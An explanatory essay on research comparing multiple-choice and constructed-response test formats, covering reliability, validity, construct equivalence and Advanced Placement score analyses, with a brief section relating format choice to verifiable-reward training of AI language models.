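# Multiple-choice and constructed-response tests: what educational testing found, and what it suggests for training AI on checkable tasks

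## Choosing an answer and producing one: the two formats and how tests are judged

Educational tests use two main question formats. In a selected-response question, the test-taker chooses an answer from given options, and multiple-choice is the main kind. In a constructed-response question, the test-taker produces the answer, which may be a single word, an essay or the design of an experiment. Researchers, many of them in the United States, have compared the two formats for about a century. Selected responses are cheap and quick to score, while constructed responses are usually closer to the work schools want students to be able to do.

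Take a question about the First World War. In multiple-choice form it might run:

> Which event led most directly to the United States' declaration of war on Germany in April 1917?
>
> A. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand
> B. Germany's return to unrestricted submarine warfare
> C. The German invasion of Belgium
> D. The Treaty of Brest-Litovsk

Test developers call the part of a question that poses the problem the stem, and they call the wrong options distractors. The constructed-response version has only a stem: "Explain in a paragraph why the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917."

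In the multiple-choice version, the scorer sees only a letter, and a clerk or a machine can give the mark for B. But students can arrive at B in different ways. One knows about the submarine campaign. Another could not have named it but recognises it on the page. A third remembers only dates and can rule out A and C, which belong to 1914, and D, which belongs to 1918. A student who guesses blindly has one chance in four. When students write a paragraph instead, the scorer can see whether they bring up submarines unprompted and connect them to American ships and lives. They may also mention something that wasn't among the options, such as the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany proposed an alliance to Mexico. But the scorer also sees their spelling and fluency, and has to decide how much these should count.

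Livingston makes much the same distinction in *Constructed-Response Test Questions*, a 2009 article for the American test developer Educational Testing Service. A multiple-choice history test can show whether students can tell correct statements about how facts are related from incorrect ones, but not whether they can write a well-reasoned essay. Livingston objects that if the distractors are made more like the right answer, some people who know the answer will choose a distractor, even though the change would stop vague recognition from being enough.

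Scoring the paragraph requires a rubric, a set of written rules for awarding points. An analytic rubric awards points for separate features, such as one point for naming the submarine campaign, one for explaining its effect on the United States, and one for giving a second cause. With a holistic rubric, the scorer gives the whole answer a single mark, guided by sample answers at each level. Livingston reports that analytic scoring is more consistent between scorers, but it works well only where scorers can judge the features separately. The analytic rubric in this example would give full marks to three correct sentences even if they did not form a coherent paragraph.

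### From true-or-false to portfolios

Many formats lie between a multiple-choice question and an essay. Bennett, Ward and colleagues (1990), in *Toward a Framework for Constructed-Response Items*, arranged them by how tightly each constrains the response. When 27 test developers sorted 46 questions into these categories, a median of two developers per question disagreed with the intended category. Scalise and Gifford (2006), in *Computer-Based Assessment in E-Learning*, built a similar scale with seven steps and 28 question types. The examples in the table are invented.

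| Step | What the test-taker does | Example on the war |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Picks one option from a short list | The four-option question above |
| Selection or identification | Judges or picks several items | Mark each of six statements true or false |
| Reordering or rearrangement | Sorts or orders given material | Put five events in order of date |
| Substitution or correction | Finds and replaces an error | Correct the wrong date in a sentence |
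| Completion | Supplies a word, number or short phrase | Name the kind of warfare that Germany resumed in 1917 |
| Construction | Composes a longer response | Write the paragraph, or a full essay |
| Presentation or portfolio | Carries out a project or collects work | Research a local regiment and present the findings |

Work at the bottom of the table is usually called performance assessment. The test-taker carries out a realistic task, such as an experiment or a long problem, or hands in a portfolio. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Testing in American Schools* (1992), a report to the US Congress, counts even short written answers as performance assessment, whereas Livingston uses the term only for tasks that cannot be done on paper.

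Scoring does not get steadily harder down the table. In a second experiment by Bennett and colleagues, scorers agreed most on questions where the examinee chose from an extended set of options and least on reordering questions, which are still fairly constrained. Computers can also score some answers that test-takers produce themselves. Livingston describes a program that determines whether a formula written by the test-taker is algebraically equivalent to the correct one.

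### How multiple-choice entered mass testing

Frederick J. Kelly invented the multiple-choice item in 1914. *Retrospective on educational testing and assessment in the 20th century* (Clarke, Madaus and colleagues, 2000) traces its spread to the First World War, when the US Army gave group intelligence tests to some two million recruits to classify them quickly. Earlier intelligence tests had needed a trained psychologist for each person, but unskilled clerks could score multiple-choice items.

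College admissions followed on 23 June 1926, when 8,040 candidates sat the first Scholastic Aptitude Test, or SAT. The College Board, which ran common entrance examinations for American colleges, had set essays since 1901 and says it wanted a more standardised way to compare applicants from different high schools. Frontline's *The 1926 SAT* describes the new test as primarily multiple-choice, with nine sub-tests that included analogies, arithmetic and an artificial language. Pew Research Center's *For the 100th anniversary of the SAT* (2026) reports that it had 315 questions in 97 minutes, or about 18 seconds each, and students were told beforehand that they would probably not finish. The present SAT has 98 questions in 134 minutes.

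By the late 1940s the College Board had abandoned its essay examinations, partly because, Clarke and colleagues write, studies had found that the SAT predicted college performance as well as the essays did. The high-speed scanner of 1955 cut the cost of testing every student in a state to two or three dollars each, with results in two to four weeks. The number of states with a mandated assessment programme rose from one in 1960 to 35 by 1985. The SAT has since moved slightly back toward constructed response, and some of its mathematics questions have required students to write in an answer since 1994.

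### Reliability, and the price of a long answer

A test can cover only a sample of what a person knows, so a score is an estimate. The knowledge or ability that the test is meant to measure is called the construct. For the question about 1917, the construct might be knowledge of the events of the war or the ability to explain a historical cause. Answering B is decent evidence of that knowledge but weak evidence of the ability to explain.

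Reliability is the consistency of scores. In *Understanding Reliability*, Traub and Rowley (1991) imagine one student taking the same test over and over without learning or tiring. The average of the scores is the student's true score, and the scatter around it is measurement error. Across a group of students, reliability is the share of the variance in scores (a measure of how widely they spread) that comes from differences in true scores. If the variance is 100 and true scores account for 90 of it, reliability is 0.90.

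Since nobody can observe a true score, researchers often give the same people two matched versions of a test and compute the correlation between the scores. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relation. Traub and Rowley gave 199 eighth-grade students two matched 30-question multiple-choice mathematics tests and found a correlation of 0.63. One student scored 5 on one version and 16 on the other, and another fell from 27 to 16. Both tests had objective scoring, so the differences came from other sources, such as lucky guesses, the students' mood that day or the particular questions.

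Essay tests have these problems and others. Scorers may disagree, and because essays take so long, a test has room for only a few, so a student's result depends heavily on which topics happen to come up. Traub and Rowley conclude that, for a given amount of testing time, many short, objectively scored questions generally yield more reliable scores than a few long tasks.

The Spearman–Brown formula puts a figure on this. If a test has reliability r, a test n times as long has reliability:

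**n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

Suppose a half-hour essay has a reliability of 0.40 and a half-hour multiple-choice test has a reliability of 0.75 (both numbers are invented). Two essays together would have a reliability of 0.80 / 1.40, or about 0.57, and four would have about 0.73. Reaching 0.90 would take thirteen and a half essays, or nearly seven hours of writing, compared with an hour and a half of multiple-choice testing.

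The formula assumes that the added questions work like the old ones and that students approach them in the same way, assumptions that are less likely to hold over seven hours of essays. The traditional derivation also requires the parts of the test to be parallel, or statistically interchangeable. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* (Ellis and Sijtsma, 2024) showed that a long test follows the formula under much weaker conditions, provided that its questions are drawn at random from a large pool and their errors are uncorrelated. The paper's simulations found that the formula can overestimate the reliability of short tests that mix several abilities.

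### Validity and test-wiseness

A test can produce consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing. Validity is how well the evidence supports the way people interpret and use the scores. Experts disagree about whether that evidence should include the test's effects on students and schools.

A change that makes a test look more reliable can make it less valid. Traub and Rowley note that a strict time limit may raise apparent reliability, because people differ consistently in how fast they work, but the test then measures speed along with whatever it was supposed to measure. By that reasoning, the 1926 SAT, which allowed 18 seconds a question, was partly a test of speed.

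Multiple-choice questions are especially prone to a similar problem, test-wiseness, which is the skill of finding the right option without the knowledge the question is meant to test. Suppose option B had read "Germany's decision in early 1917 to let its submarines sink merchant ships without warning", next to three options of four to six words. A student who knows nothing about the war but has noticed that question-writers take most care over the correct answer would choose B. Such a student can also rule out two options that mean the same thing, since only one answer can be right, and any option that does not fit the grammar of the stem.

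Blind guessing mostly adds random error, whose effect shrinks as questions are added. Adding questions doesn't remove the advantage of test-wiseness, because someone who is good at spotting clues will be good at it on every version of the test. That person will have a high true score in Traub and Rowley's sense, which is only an average over repeated testings. They class the advantage as bias, which is separate from measurement error, so a reliability figure doesn't reveal it.

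### Whether two tests measure the same thing

Suppose that students take both a multiple-choice test and an essay, and the scores correlate at 0.54. That looks like two loosely related abilities. Yet error in either test lowers the correlation, even if the underlying ability is identical. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction:

**corrected correlation = r / √(rel1 × rel2)**

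Here r is the observed correlation, and rel1 and rel2 are the reliabilities of the two tests. In the earlier example, the multiple-choice test has a reliability of 0.90 and the essay 0.40. The product is 0.36, and its square root is 0.60. Even if the two tests measured exactly the same ability, their expected correlation would be no higher than 0.60. An observed correlation of 0.54 therefore becomes 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90 after correction. When the corrected correlation is close to 1, researchers speak of construct equivalence, meaning that the two tests rank people on the same ability, apart from error.

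The correction met opposition at once. Traub recounts in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective* that the statistician Karl Pearson called the formula "clearly wrong" because it could give correlations above 1, which are impossible. Spearman replied that sampling error could cause this, and that such values should be set to 1. William Brown raised the more troublesome objection that errors of measurement are not really random. If reading speed helps a student on both tests, the formula counts that advantage as shared ability.

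The corrected correlation also depends heavily on the reliabilities used to compute it. If the essay's reliability were 0.50, the corrected correlation in the example would fall from 0.90 to about 0.80, and if it were 0.35, the correlation would rise to 0.96. Underestimating an essay's reliability therefore makes the essay look more like the multiple-choice test than it is. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, also passes on the caution that the correction does not change the tests' quality or predictive power. An essay with a reliability of 0.40 is still a poor basis for a decision about one student, however high the corrected correlation.

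### Measuring an ability and training it

Even a corrected correlation of 1 would describe a group of people at one moment, and wouldn't show whether their scores on the two formats would change together. Livingston compares this to judging schoolchildren's strength by their height. Taller children tend to be stronger, so height would rank them for strength fairly well. But if they all did three months of physical training, they would get stronger and measuring their height wouldn't show it. Similarly, students could all become better at writing historical explanations without any change in their multiple-choice scores. Practice on multiple-choice questions might also raise those scores without improving the explanations.

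Research on the two formats has to separate two questions. The first is whether a format measures an ability well among people as they are. The second is what happens to learners and their teachers once they train towards that format. Correlations and reliabilities help answer the first question. Evidence on the second has to come from experiments on how people study, or from records of what happened in schools when rewards came to depend on scores.

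Developers of AI language models face the choice of format because of how the models are trained. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, each answer receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes answers with high rewards more likely. This takes a great many answers, so the reward has to be something a computer can work out. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and for a piece of code, it can run tests. Training on such automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A paragraph on why the United States entered the war can't be checked this way. A developer can have people or another model grade it against a rubric, though this adds expense or makes the grades less consistent, or can rewrite the task in a checkable form, such as a multiple-choice question. The model then trains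 on the rewritten question, so it matters both how well the question measures the model's ability and whether training on it improves the paragraphs the model writes.

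## The same questions in both formats: do they measure the same ability?

Researchers can find out whether a format changes what a test measures by keeping the questions and changing only how students answer them. Traub and Fisher (1977) did this in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, using two sets of questions on mathematical reasoning and two on verbal comprehension. They put each set into three formats and gave the resulting twelve tests to 199 eighth-graders.

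The three formats were constructed response, standard multiple-choice, and Coombs multiple-choice. In Coombs multiple-choice, students cross out every option they think is wrong, and they get partial credit for ruling out some but not all of the distractors.

Two sets of questions for each ability let researchers separate the effect of format from measurement error. Suppose that the two written verbal tests correlate at 0.70, as do the two multiple-choice ones (invented figures). If the formats measure the same ability, a written test should also correlate with a multiple-choice test at about 0.70. A correlation of 0.55 would be too low, because Spearman's correction for measurement error would raise it only to 0.79 rather than to 1.

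Traub and Fisher counted two formats as equivalent if they measured the same attribute, even if their scores differed in scale and amount of error. They compared three formats in pairs for each ability, making six comparisons in all. The data were consistent with equivalence for all three mathematics pairs and for the two multiple-choice versions of the verbal tests. Traub and Fisher rejected equivalence only between the constructed-response verbal tests and each of the multiple-choice versions.

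Traub and Fisher also gave the eighth-graders tests of recall and recognition memory, risk-taking and the ability to follow directions, because these traits might explain a difference between the formats. For instance, a student who recognises things easily but recalls them badly should gain from seeing options, and a cautious student may not want to guess. They ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could account for the correlations among many tests. It produced two large factors, mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and three small ones. Only one of the small factors seemed related to format, and only weakly, and the extra tests did not correlate with the small factors as expected.

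The verbal result therefore has no tested explanation. The options in a comprehension question may give students more information than those in a calculation. A student who has to write down what a passage implies must find the implication and put it into words, while the multiple-choice version lists it with three or four other options. The mathematics result is also limited, because with 199 students, a modest effect of format could easily have gone undetected.

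Later research mostly agrees with the mathematics finding. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016), in *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS*, report that Michael Rodriguez's 2003 synthesis found an average correlation between the two formats close to 1 when both used the same question stem, and lower otherwise. In some of the other studies they review, a statistical model with a separate factor for each format fitted the scores better than a single-factor model. The two factors correlated at 0.74 to 0.94 in one of these studies and at 0.94 or more in another.

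But when the stems differ, the content usually does too, so a correlation of 0.74 can't be attributed to format alone. This is especially true of essays, because an examining board that pays for essay scoring generally wants the essay to test something the multiple-choice section does not. Hollingworth, Beard and Proctor (2007), in *An Investigation of Item Type in a Standards-Based Assessment*, quote Rodriguez's answer to whether the two formats measure the same thinking: "They do if we write them to do so."

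Matched stems have the opposite weakness, because researchers can only match a stem that works in both formats, which in practice means a question with a short, definite answer. The correlations near 1 come from such questions.

### The format changes the difficulty

In *On Varying Item Difficulty by Changing the Response Format*, Hohensinn and Kubinger (2009) found that it can be hard to match questions across formats. Subject experts rewrote twelve questions from a mathematics test, taken by 3,143 Austrian eighth-graders in 2008, so that each existed in two formats. In the "1 of 6" format, students picked one option from six. In the "2 of 5" format, they had to mark exactly the two correct options, and in the "grid" format they worked out a number and filled it in. Different students got the two versions of a question. The experts could rarely turn an ordinary question into a "2 of 5" because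 most problems have only one solution. The one time they tried, the two correct options were the same value written as a fraction and as a division, and the question became much easier.

To check whether the formats measured one ability, Hohensinn and Kubinger used the Rasch model, in which a student's chance of success depends only on the gap between the student's ability and the question's difficulty:

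**P(correct) = e^(ability − difficulty) / (1 + e^(ability − difficulty))**

If grid questions drew on an extra skill, they might be relatively harder for some groups than for others, and the model would fit badly. Hohensinn and Kubinger split the students by score, gender, mother tongue and region. After they dropped two of the 31 questions, the model fitted well in every split.

After the researchers excluded the flawed pair, the "2 of 5" format was 0.35 units harder than "1 of 6". A student with a 50% chance of answering a "1 of 6" question correctly would have about a 41% chance on the "2 of 5" version. The grid format was an estimated 0.13 units harder, too little to distinguish from zero with so few pairs.

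Much of this seems to depend on the distractors. In one pair, 41.7% of the students who got the grid version wrote the same wrong number, and 20.6% wrote the right one. That wrong number was also among the options in the "1 of 6" version, and the two versions were about equally difficult. In another pair, no single mistake was common, and the grid version tended to be harder. When the options leave out the mistakes students usually make, students who make one won't find their answer among the options and will know to try again.

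A change in difficulty matters for a pass mark, but it need not change how test-takers rank. Hohensinn and Kubinger later ran a similar experiment on language, keeping the stems constant and presenting the formats at random. According to Schult and Sparfeldt's summary, the results again showed no need for a separate measurement model for each format, although the multiple-choice questions tended to be easier. Results from ordinary course exams are similar. In three psychology courses, Bleske-Rechek (2006) found that only a small fraction of students consistently did better on one type of question, such as multiple-choice, than on another, such as short-answer.

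### Precision for average and for exceptional students

Schult and Sparfeldt's own analysis used two international tests of fourth-graders, the 2006 PIRLS reading test and the 2007 TIMSS mathematics test. Each has roughly equal numbers of multiple-choice and constructed-response questions. Schult and Sparfeldt sorted the questions by format and calculated how precisely each set would measure children at every level of ability, using estimates based on 119,413 children in reading and 160,922 in mathematics.

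In reading, multiple-choice was more precise for children within one standard deviation of the average, which is about two-thirds of them. Constructed response was more precise for children more than two standard deviations above or below the average. In mathematics, multiple-choice was more precise over a narrower range, from just above the average to 1.8 standard deviations above it.

This is probably due more to the questions than to the formats. A question gives the most information about students who have a middling chance of answering it correctly, and the constructed-response questions varied more in difficulty. Both tests had few very easy or very hard multiple-choice questions, though Schult and Sparfeldt point out that test developers can write them.

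They also compared the scores with school grades, using the German children in each sample. Scores in either format correlated with grades at about 0.5, and the two correlations differed by 0.01 in reading and 0.02 in mathematics. The only larger effect was among the best quarter of readers, for whom adding constructed-response questions to a short multiple-choice test raised the correlation with grades by 0.06 more than adding multiple-choice questions did.

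These small differences are a lower bound, because developers of such tests try their questions out beforehand and often remove those that do not fit a single scale. A written question that called on an ability the multiple-choice questions missed would be a likely candidate for removal. The PIRLS developers also used the two formats for somewhat different purposes. Of the questions that asked children to make a straightforward inference, 29 were multiple-choice and 14 were constructed-response, but of those that asked them to interpret and integrate ideas, only 6 were multiple-choice and 28 were constructed-response.

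### Proposing a hypothesis and picking one

The best evidence that format can change what a test measures comes from a task that resembles scientific work. Frederiksen and Ward (1978), in *Measures for the Study of Creativity in Scientific Problem-Solving*, developed a test called Formulating Hypotheses. Each problem describes a study, shows its results and states the main finding, and the student writes down hypotheses that might explain it. In the sample problem, a study of 822 children, average later IQ rose from 84.8 among those lightest at birth to 95.9 among the heaviest. A student might suggest that poor nutrition in pregnancy affects both birth weight and brain development, or that poverty lowers both birth weight and IQ. The student then has to mark the best of their hypotheses.

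To set up the scoring, four people sorted the answers of 50 students into categories, revised the categories until they agreed, and ranked the categories by quality. Scorers could then assign each new answer to a category, and a computer could calculate the scores. Some scores reflected the quality of a student's ideas. Others counted all the ideas, or only the unusual ones, which each made up no more than 5% of all responses.

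Carlson, Frederiksen and Ward's *Construct Validity of Free-Response and Machine Scorable Versions of a Test* (1978; also published as a journal article in 1980) compared this test with a version in which students chose hypotheses from a list. The researchers gave 172 psychology students in their final year of college six free-response problems, then eight machine-scorable ones. Even after correction for unreliability, the correlations between the two versions were too low for the researchers to treat the versions as parallel. The correlations were lowest for the number of hypotheses.

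The students had also taken tests of reasoning, vocabulary, knowledge of psychology and divergent production (the ability to come up with many different ideas from one starting point). The researchers also had their scores on the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), which American graduate schools use for admission. In both versions, the quality of a student's hypotheses correlated with reasoning, flexibility of thought and knowledge of psychology, as did GRE scores. Only the number of hypotheses in the free-response version correlated with divergent production. Carlson and colleagues concluded that the machine-scorable version would add little to what the GRE already measured, but that the free-response version would measure something new.

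It is less certain how much that something is worth. Frederiksen and Ward followed up graduate-school applicants who had taken their tests. Those who had produced more ideas, and more unusual ones, were more likely to report having worked on research, published papers or built research apparatus. GRE scores were worse at predicting these accomplishments but better at predicting conventional marks of quality. However, the accomplishments were self-reported, and in the study by Carlson and colleagues, students who wrote more hypotheses also tended to score higher on anxiety. The number of ideas students produce also depends on what they think the examiner wants. In *Effects of Models of Creative Performance on Ability to Formulate Hypotheses*, Evans and Frederiksen (1972) showed students model answers that stressed either quantity or quality, and both kinds changed how the students responded.

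Sternberg, Wong and Sternberg (2019), in *The Relation of Tests of Scientific Reasoning to Each Other*, compared the formats more closely by using the same scenarios in both. They randomly assigned 139 undergraduates to one of two forms, so that half saw a given scenario as multiple-choice and half as free response. In one scenario, plants given 150 millilitres of water grow taller than plants given 50. Free-response students wrote as many alternative explanations as they could, while multiple-choice students picked the most plausible of five, one of which was that the taller plants had also received more sunlight and nutrients. Other scenarios asked students to design experiments or assess conclusions. Across all the scenarios, total scores in the two formats correlated at only 0.28.

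The 0.28 correlation is hard to interpret because each student answered only nine questions in each format, and scores on short tests contain a lot of error. Sternberg and colleagues report a reliability of 0.44, but it may not be suitable for correcting the correlation. It is also the value the Spearman–Brown formula gives for two halves of a test that correlate at 0.28 (2 × 0.28 / 1.28). If they calculated it that way, they treated the two formats as halves of a single test. Using it in the correction would then mean assuming that the formats measure the same ability, which is what the correction is supposed to help determine.

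The correlations with other tests are more informative. Multiple-choice scores correlated at 0.33 with SAT reading scores and at 0.25 with a test of completing number series, while free-response scores correlated at 0.12 and 0.05. The formats did not differ significantly on two further tests, so the support is partial, but it agrees with the study by Carlson and colleagues. Adding answer options made a test of scientific thinking more like an ordinary ability test. *Trait Equivalence as Construct Validity of Score Interpretation Across Multiple Methods* (1991), a memorandum from Educational Testing Service, counts two formats as equivalent only if they correlate with each other and have the same relations with other measures.

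### Why ill-structured problems come apart

The birth-weight problem is ill-structured because it doesn't specify which facts are relevant, how many answers there should be or when the student has finished. The student has to think of possible explanations, judge them and decide when to stop looking. A printed list supplies possible explanations and leaves the student to judge them.

Listing the options usually removes much less of the work from a calculation question. Most students still have to do the sum to know which option is right, although some can work backwards by trying each one. In a short factual question, the options replace recall with recognition, but people who know more history, for example, tend to do better at both, so the ranking hardly changes. Judging explanations and thinking of them seem to be less closely related. A careful, well-informed student may see at once which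 of five hypotheses is best and still struggle to write down more than two.

Frederiksen (1981), in *The Real Test Bias*, similarly reported that format made little difference for tests of basic skills but did matter for other tests. Researchers at Educational Testing Service tried two ways around this problem. Carlson, Ward and Woisetschlaeger (1983), in *Ill-Structured Problems as Multiple-Choice Items*, built some features of ill-structured problems into multiple-choice questions. These resembled a type of logical reasoning question but left the examinee to work out more of the assumptions. Carlson and Ward (1988), in *A New Look at Formulating Hypotheses Items*, kept the written hypotheses and looked for ways to have a computer recognise and score them, since the cost of scoring was one of the main obstacles to using such problems in a real examination.

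### What a high correlation leaves open

A corrected correlation close to 1 does not necessarily mean that both formats call on a single skill. Bennett, Rock and Wang (1991), in *Equivalence of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, found that one factor was enough to explain scores on both sections of the Advanced Placement computer science examination, which American high-school students take after a year-long course. They suggested that the two kinds of question might require overlapping thought processes, but also that a one-year course gives students "limited opportunity for skill differentiation".

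Reading a program and writing one could be separate skills, for example, and still produce this result. Students who had a good teacher or did their homework would improve at both, while others would fall behind at both. Nobody in the sample would have spent the year learning only to read programs, so the scores couldn't show how such a student would do.

A made-up numerical example illustrates Livingston's comparison with height and strength. Suppose that choosing correct explanations and writing them are separate skills that a class has learned together. Scores on each have a standard deviation of 10 points, and they correlate at 0.95. If a teacher then drills the whole class on multiple-choice questions, and every student gains 20 points at choosing and none at writing, the correlation stays at 0.95.

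Suppose that only a random half of the class gets the drill. The variance of the choosing scores doubles from 100 to 200, because the drilled students' scores have moved away from the others'. The covariance, which measures how far the two scores vary together, stays at 95. The correlation falls to 95 / √(200 × 100), or about 0.67. The earlier correlation of 0.95 held for students who had learned both skills side by side, but no longer holds once some of them have practised only one.

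If choosing and writing were one skill, the drill would have raised both scores. Testing this requires an experiment that trains one task and then measures both. The psychologist John Baer ran an experiment of this kind in the 1990s on two kinds of creative writing. Seventy-nine seventh-graders received training in divergent-thinking skills relevant to poetry, and they and a matched control group later wrote poems and stories for experts to judge. The training had a significantly greater effect on the creativity of the poems than on that of the stories. Both tasks were constructed responses, so the experiment doesn't compare formats, but it shows that training can improve one skill more than a closely related one.

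## Advanced Placement examinations: what an essay adds and what it costs

The College Board's Advanced Placement (AP) examinations are taken at the end of a course, and many colleges give credit for a grade of 3 or more out of 5. They have long combined the two formats, so researchers can use them to work out what written answers add to a test that already has many multiple-choice questions. *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests* (Wang, Drasgow and Liu, 2016) contrasts two questions from the 2006 US history examination. A multiple-choice question asked what the Supreme Court had found constitutional in *Korematsu v. United States*. An essay question gave students letters by women, extracts from essayists and a table of women's occupations in Massachusetts in 1837, and asked them to discuss how ideals of American womanhood changed between the Revolution and the Civil War.

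The essay demands more of the student, but it is less clear that it adds much to the score. Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993), in *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, analysed the answers of 18,462 students to the 1989 chemistry examination and of 82,842 students to the 1988 US history examination. They concluded that the constructed-response sections yielded little information beyond what the multiple-choice sections provided. Their paper appeared as a journal article in 1994, and much of the later argument about tests that combine the two formats starts from it.

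### Precision per minute

"Information" has a technical meaning here. In item response theory, the family of models that includes the Rasch model, it is the precision with which a question measures students at a given ability. For a question marked right or wrong:

**information = slope² / (P × (1 − P))**

P is the chance that a student of that ability answers correctly, and the slope is how steeply P rises with ability. If strong and weak students do about equally well on a question, the slope is near zero and the question gives almost no information. The information from a whole test is the sum of the information from its questions. The standard error, the typical size of the error in a student's estimated ability, is 1 / √information, so halving the standard error takes four times the information.

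In chemistry, students took about 19 minutes to answer one constructed-response problem. In that time they could answer 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave more than twice as much information. A 75-minute multiple-choice test was as precise as a 185-minute constructed-response test, which cost about 300 times as much to score.

Pearson and Garavaglia (1997), in *Improving the Information Value of Performance Items in Large Scale Assessments*, remark that it is unsurprising for 16 questions to give more information than one. But they accept that testing time is a fairer measure of length than the number of questions, and that multiple-choice questions gave more information for the time they took.

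The gap in history was much wider. For a student of average ability, the multiple-choice section gave 13.7 units of information in 75 minutes, or 0.18 a minute. The essays gave 1.0 unit in 105 minutes, or slightly less than 0.01 a minute. The multiple-choice section was therefore about twenty times as informative per minute. Some later papers wrongly give this ratio for chemistry, where it was about two and a half.

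On the usual scale, where students' abilities have a standard deviation of 1, the essays alone would measure an average student with a standard error of 1.0, which is as large as the typical difference between students. The multiple-choice section alone has a standard error of 0.27, and adding the essays reduces it to 0.26. If the students had spent those 105 minutes on more multiple-choice questions of the same quality, the standard error would have fallen to about 0.17.

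These calculations assume that everything on the examination measures one ability. With many multiple-choice questions and only a few essays, that ability is mostly whatever the multiple-choice questions have in common. If essays also draw on a skill of their own, such as building an argument from documents, the calculations count differences in that skill as error. The figures for history therefore show only how much the essays help measure what the multiple-choice questions already measure. Whether that is unfair to the essays depends on how much the two abilities differ.

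### Predicting an essay without reading one

In the College Board's median figures for seven AP examinations from 1982 to 1986, scores on the multiple-choice and free-response sections of the chemistry exam correlated at 0.84. Spearman's correction for measurement error raises this to about 1.0, which suggests that both sections ranked students on the same ability. In European history the corrected correlation was about 0.78, so the essays probably measured something partly different from the multiple-choice questions.

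Even so, a student's multiple-choice score predicted their score on a future set of essays better than their present essay score did, because essay scores have low reliability. An essay section's reliability is its correlation with another, equivalent essay section, and this was lower than the uncorrected correlation between multiple-choice and essay scores.

Suppose the multiple-choice section has a reliability of 0.90 and the essays 0.50 (invented figures), and take the corrected correlation of 0.78 from European history. The uncorrected correlation is then 0.78 × √(0.90 × 0.50), or 0.52. The multiple-choice score therefore predicts a student's next essay score slightly better than the present essay score does, since the two essay scores correlate at only 0.50. In general, the multiple-choice score is the better predictor whenever its reliability, multiplied by the square of the corrected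 correlation, exceeds the reliability of the essays. In this example, the essays would need a reliability above 0.55 to predict better.

On this evidence, an admissions officer who wants to predict how students will do on next year's history essays should look at their multiple-choice scores. But, as with Livingston's comparison of height and strength, the fact that these scores predict essay performance well does not show that students should practise multiple-choice questions.

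### How much weight to give the essays

In five of the seven examinations, the combined score was less reliable than the multiple-choice score alone because the essays were given too much weight.

If both sections' scores are first put on a scale with the same spread, and multiple-choice then receives a weight of w and the essays 1 − w, the reliability of the combined score is:

**(w² × rel1 + (1 − w)² × rel2 + 2w(1 − w) × r) / (w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w) × r)**

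Here rel1 and rel2 are the reliabilities of the multiple-choice and essay sections, and r is the uncorrected correlation between the two sections' scores. The numerator is the variance that comes from true scores, and the denominator is the total variance. The table uses the same partly invented example as before. Its last column gives the correlation between the combined score and an equal blend of students' true scores in the two formats, on the assumption that the examiners want to measure both abilities equally.

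| Weight on multiple-choice | Reliability of the combined score | Correlation with an equal blend of both abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 75% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The essays cut the reliability from 0.90 to 0.80 when the sections have equal weights, but raise it very slightly when the essays' weight is only 10%. Wainer and Thissen (1992), in *Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed Response Test Scores*, worked out how to combine the sections efficiently. In a later version of their argument, quoted by Childs, Elgie and colleagues (2004) in *IRT-Linked Standard Errors of Weighted Composites*, they said examiners should weight each section "by its value to the measurement goals of the test". They observed that examiners usually weight sections by the time they take, which gives the most influence to the least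 reliable marks, because essays take a great deal of time and are unreliable.

The AP programme was still doing something close to this years later. Powers and Brennan (2009), in *Multivariate Generalizability Analyses of Mixed-Format Advanced Placement Exams*, studied samples of 20,000 students in biology and in world history. The biology examination had 100 multiple-choice questions, worth 60% of the points, and four written questions. The world history examination had 70 multiple-choice questions and three written ones, with the points split equally between the two sections. In most versions of the calculations, the multiple-choice sections had a reliability of about 0.9 or higher, while two world history essays would have had a reliability of just 0.48. The combined score would have been most reliable if multiple-choice had contributed 80% to 90% of the points. Adding essays would often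 have raised reliability too, but each would have displaced 30 to 50 multiple-choice questions from a three-hour examination.

The last column of the table shows why an examining board might reasonably ignore that advice. If the board cares equally about both abilities, the best weight on multiple-choice is about 75%, although this makes the score slightly less reliable than multiple-choice alone. Including the essays is worthwhile, but the gain is small (0.92 against 0.89 without them). If the board cares mainly about writing, the best weight on multiple-choice is lower still. Childs and colleagues cite a case described by Lawrence Rudner in which the multiple-choice part of a test was more reliable, but the constructed-response part correlated better with the outcome the test was meant to predict. Weighting for reliability would have made that test a worse predictor of the outcome.

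Written questions are sometimes the more reliable part of a test. Childs and colleagues analysed the trial of an Ontario mathematics test for ninth-graders. In one version, the 23 multiple-choice questions had a reliability of 0.76 and the 23 longer written questions had a reliability of 0.88. The written questions gave the most information at every level of ability. Changing the weights raised the average standard error by only about 5% to 10%. AP history has only three essays, so scores depend much more on luck with the topics.

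### Letting candidates choose their questions

Some examining boards try to reduce this luck by letting candidates choose which questions to answer. Both examinations that Lukhele and colleagues analysed allowed some choice. A score based only on which questions a student chose gave almost as much information as the marks for the answers.

Thissen and Wainer (1992), in *Choosing*, proposed scoring students on which questions they choose. Students would read the questions and say which they would answer, without anyone having to write or mark answers. This can work if, for example, well-prepared students tend to choose a problem on chemical equilibrium and badly prepared students tend to choose one that looks familiar. The choice is then evidence of ability, much as a correct multiple-choice answer is.

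Grading candidates by which problem they chose would stop working as soon as they found out. If choosing the equilibrium problem earned a good grade, everyone would choose it, and the choice would no longer distinguish between them. The students in the AP data had no such incentive, since they expected examiners to mark their answers. The result is mainly a warning that two measures can provide almost equal information about a group of students even though one would be useless as a target.

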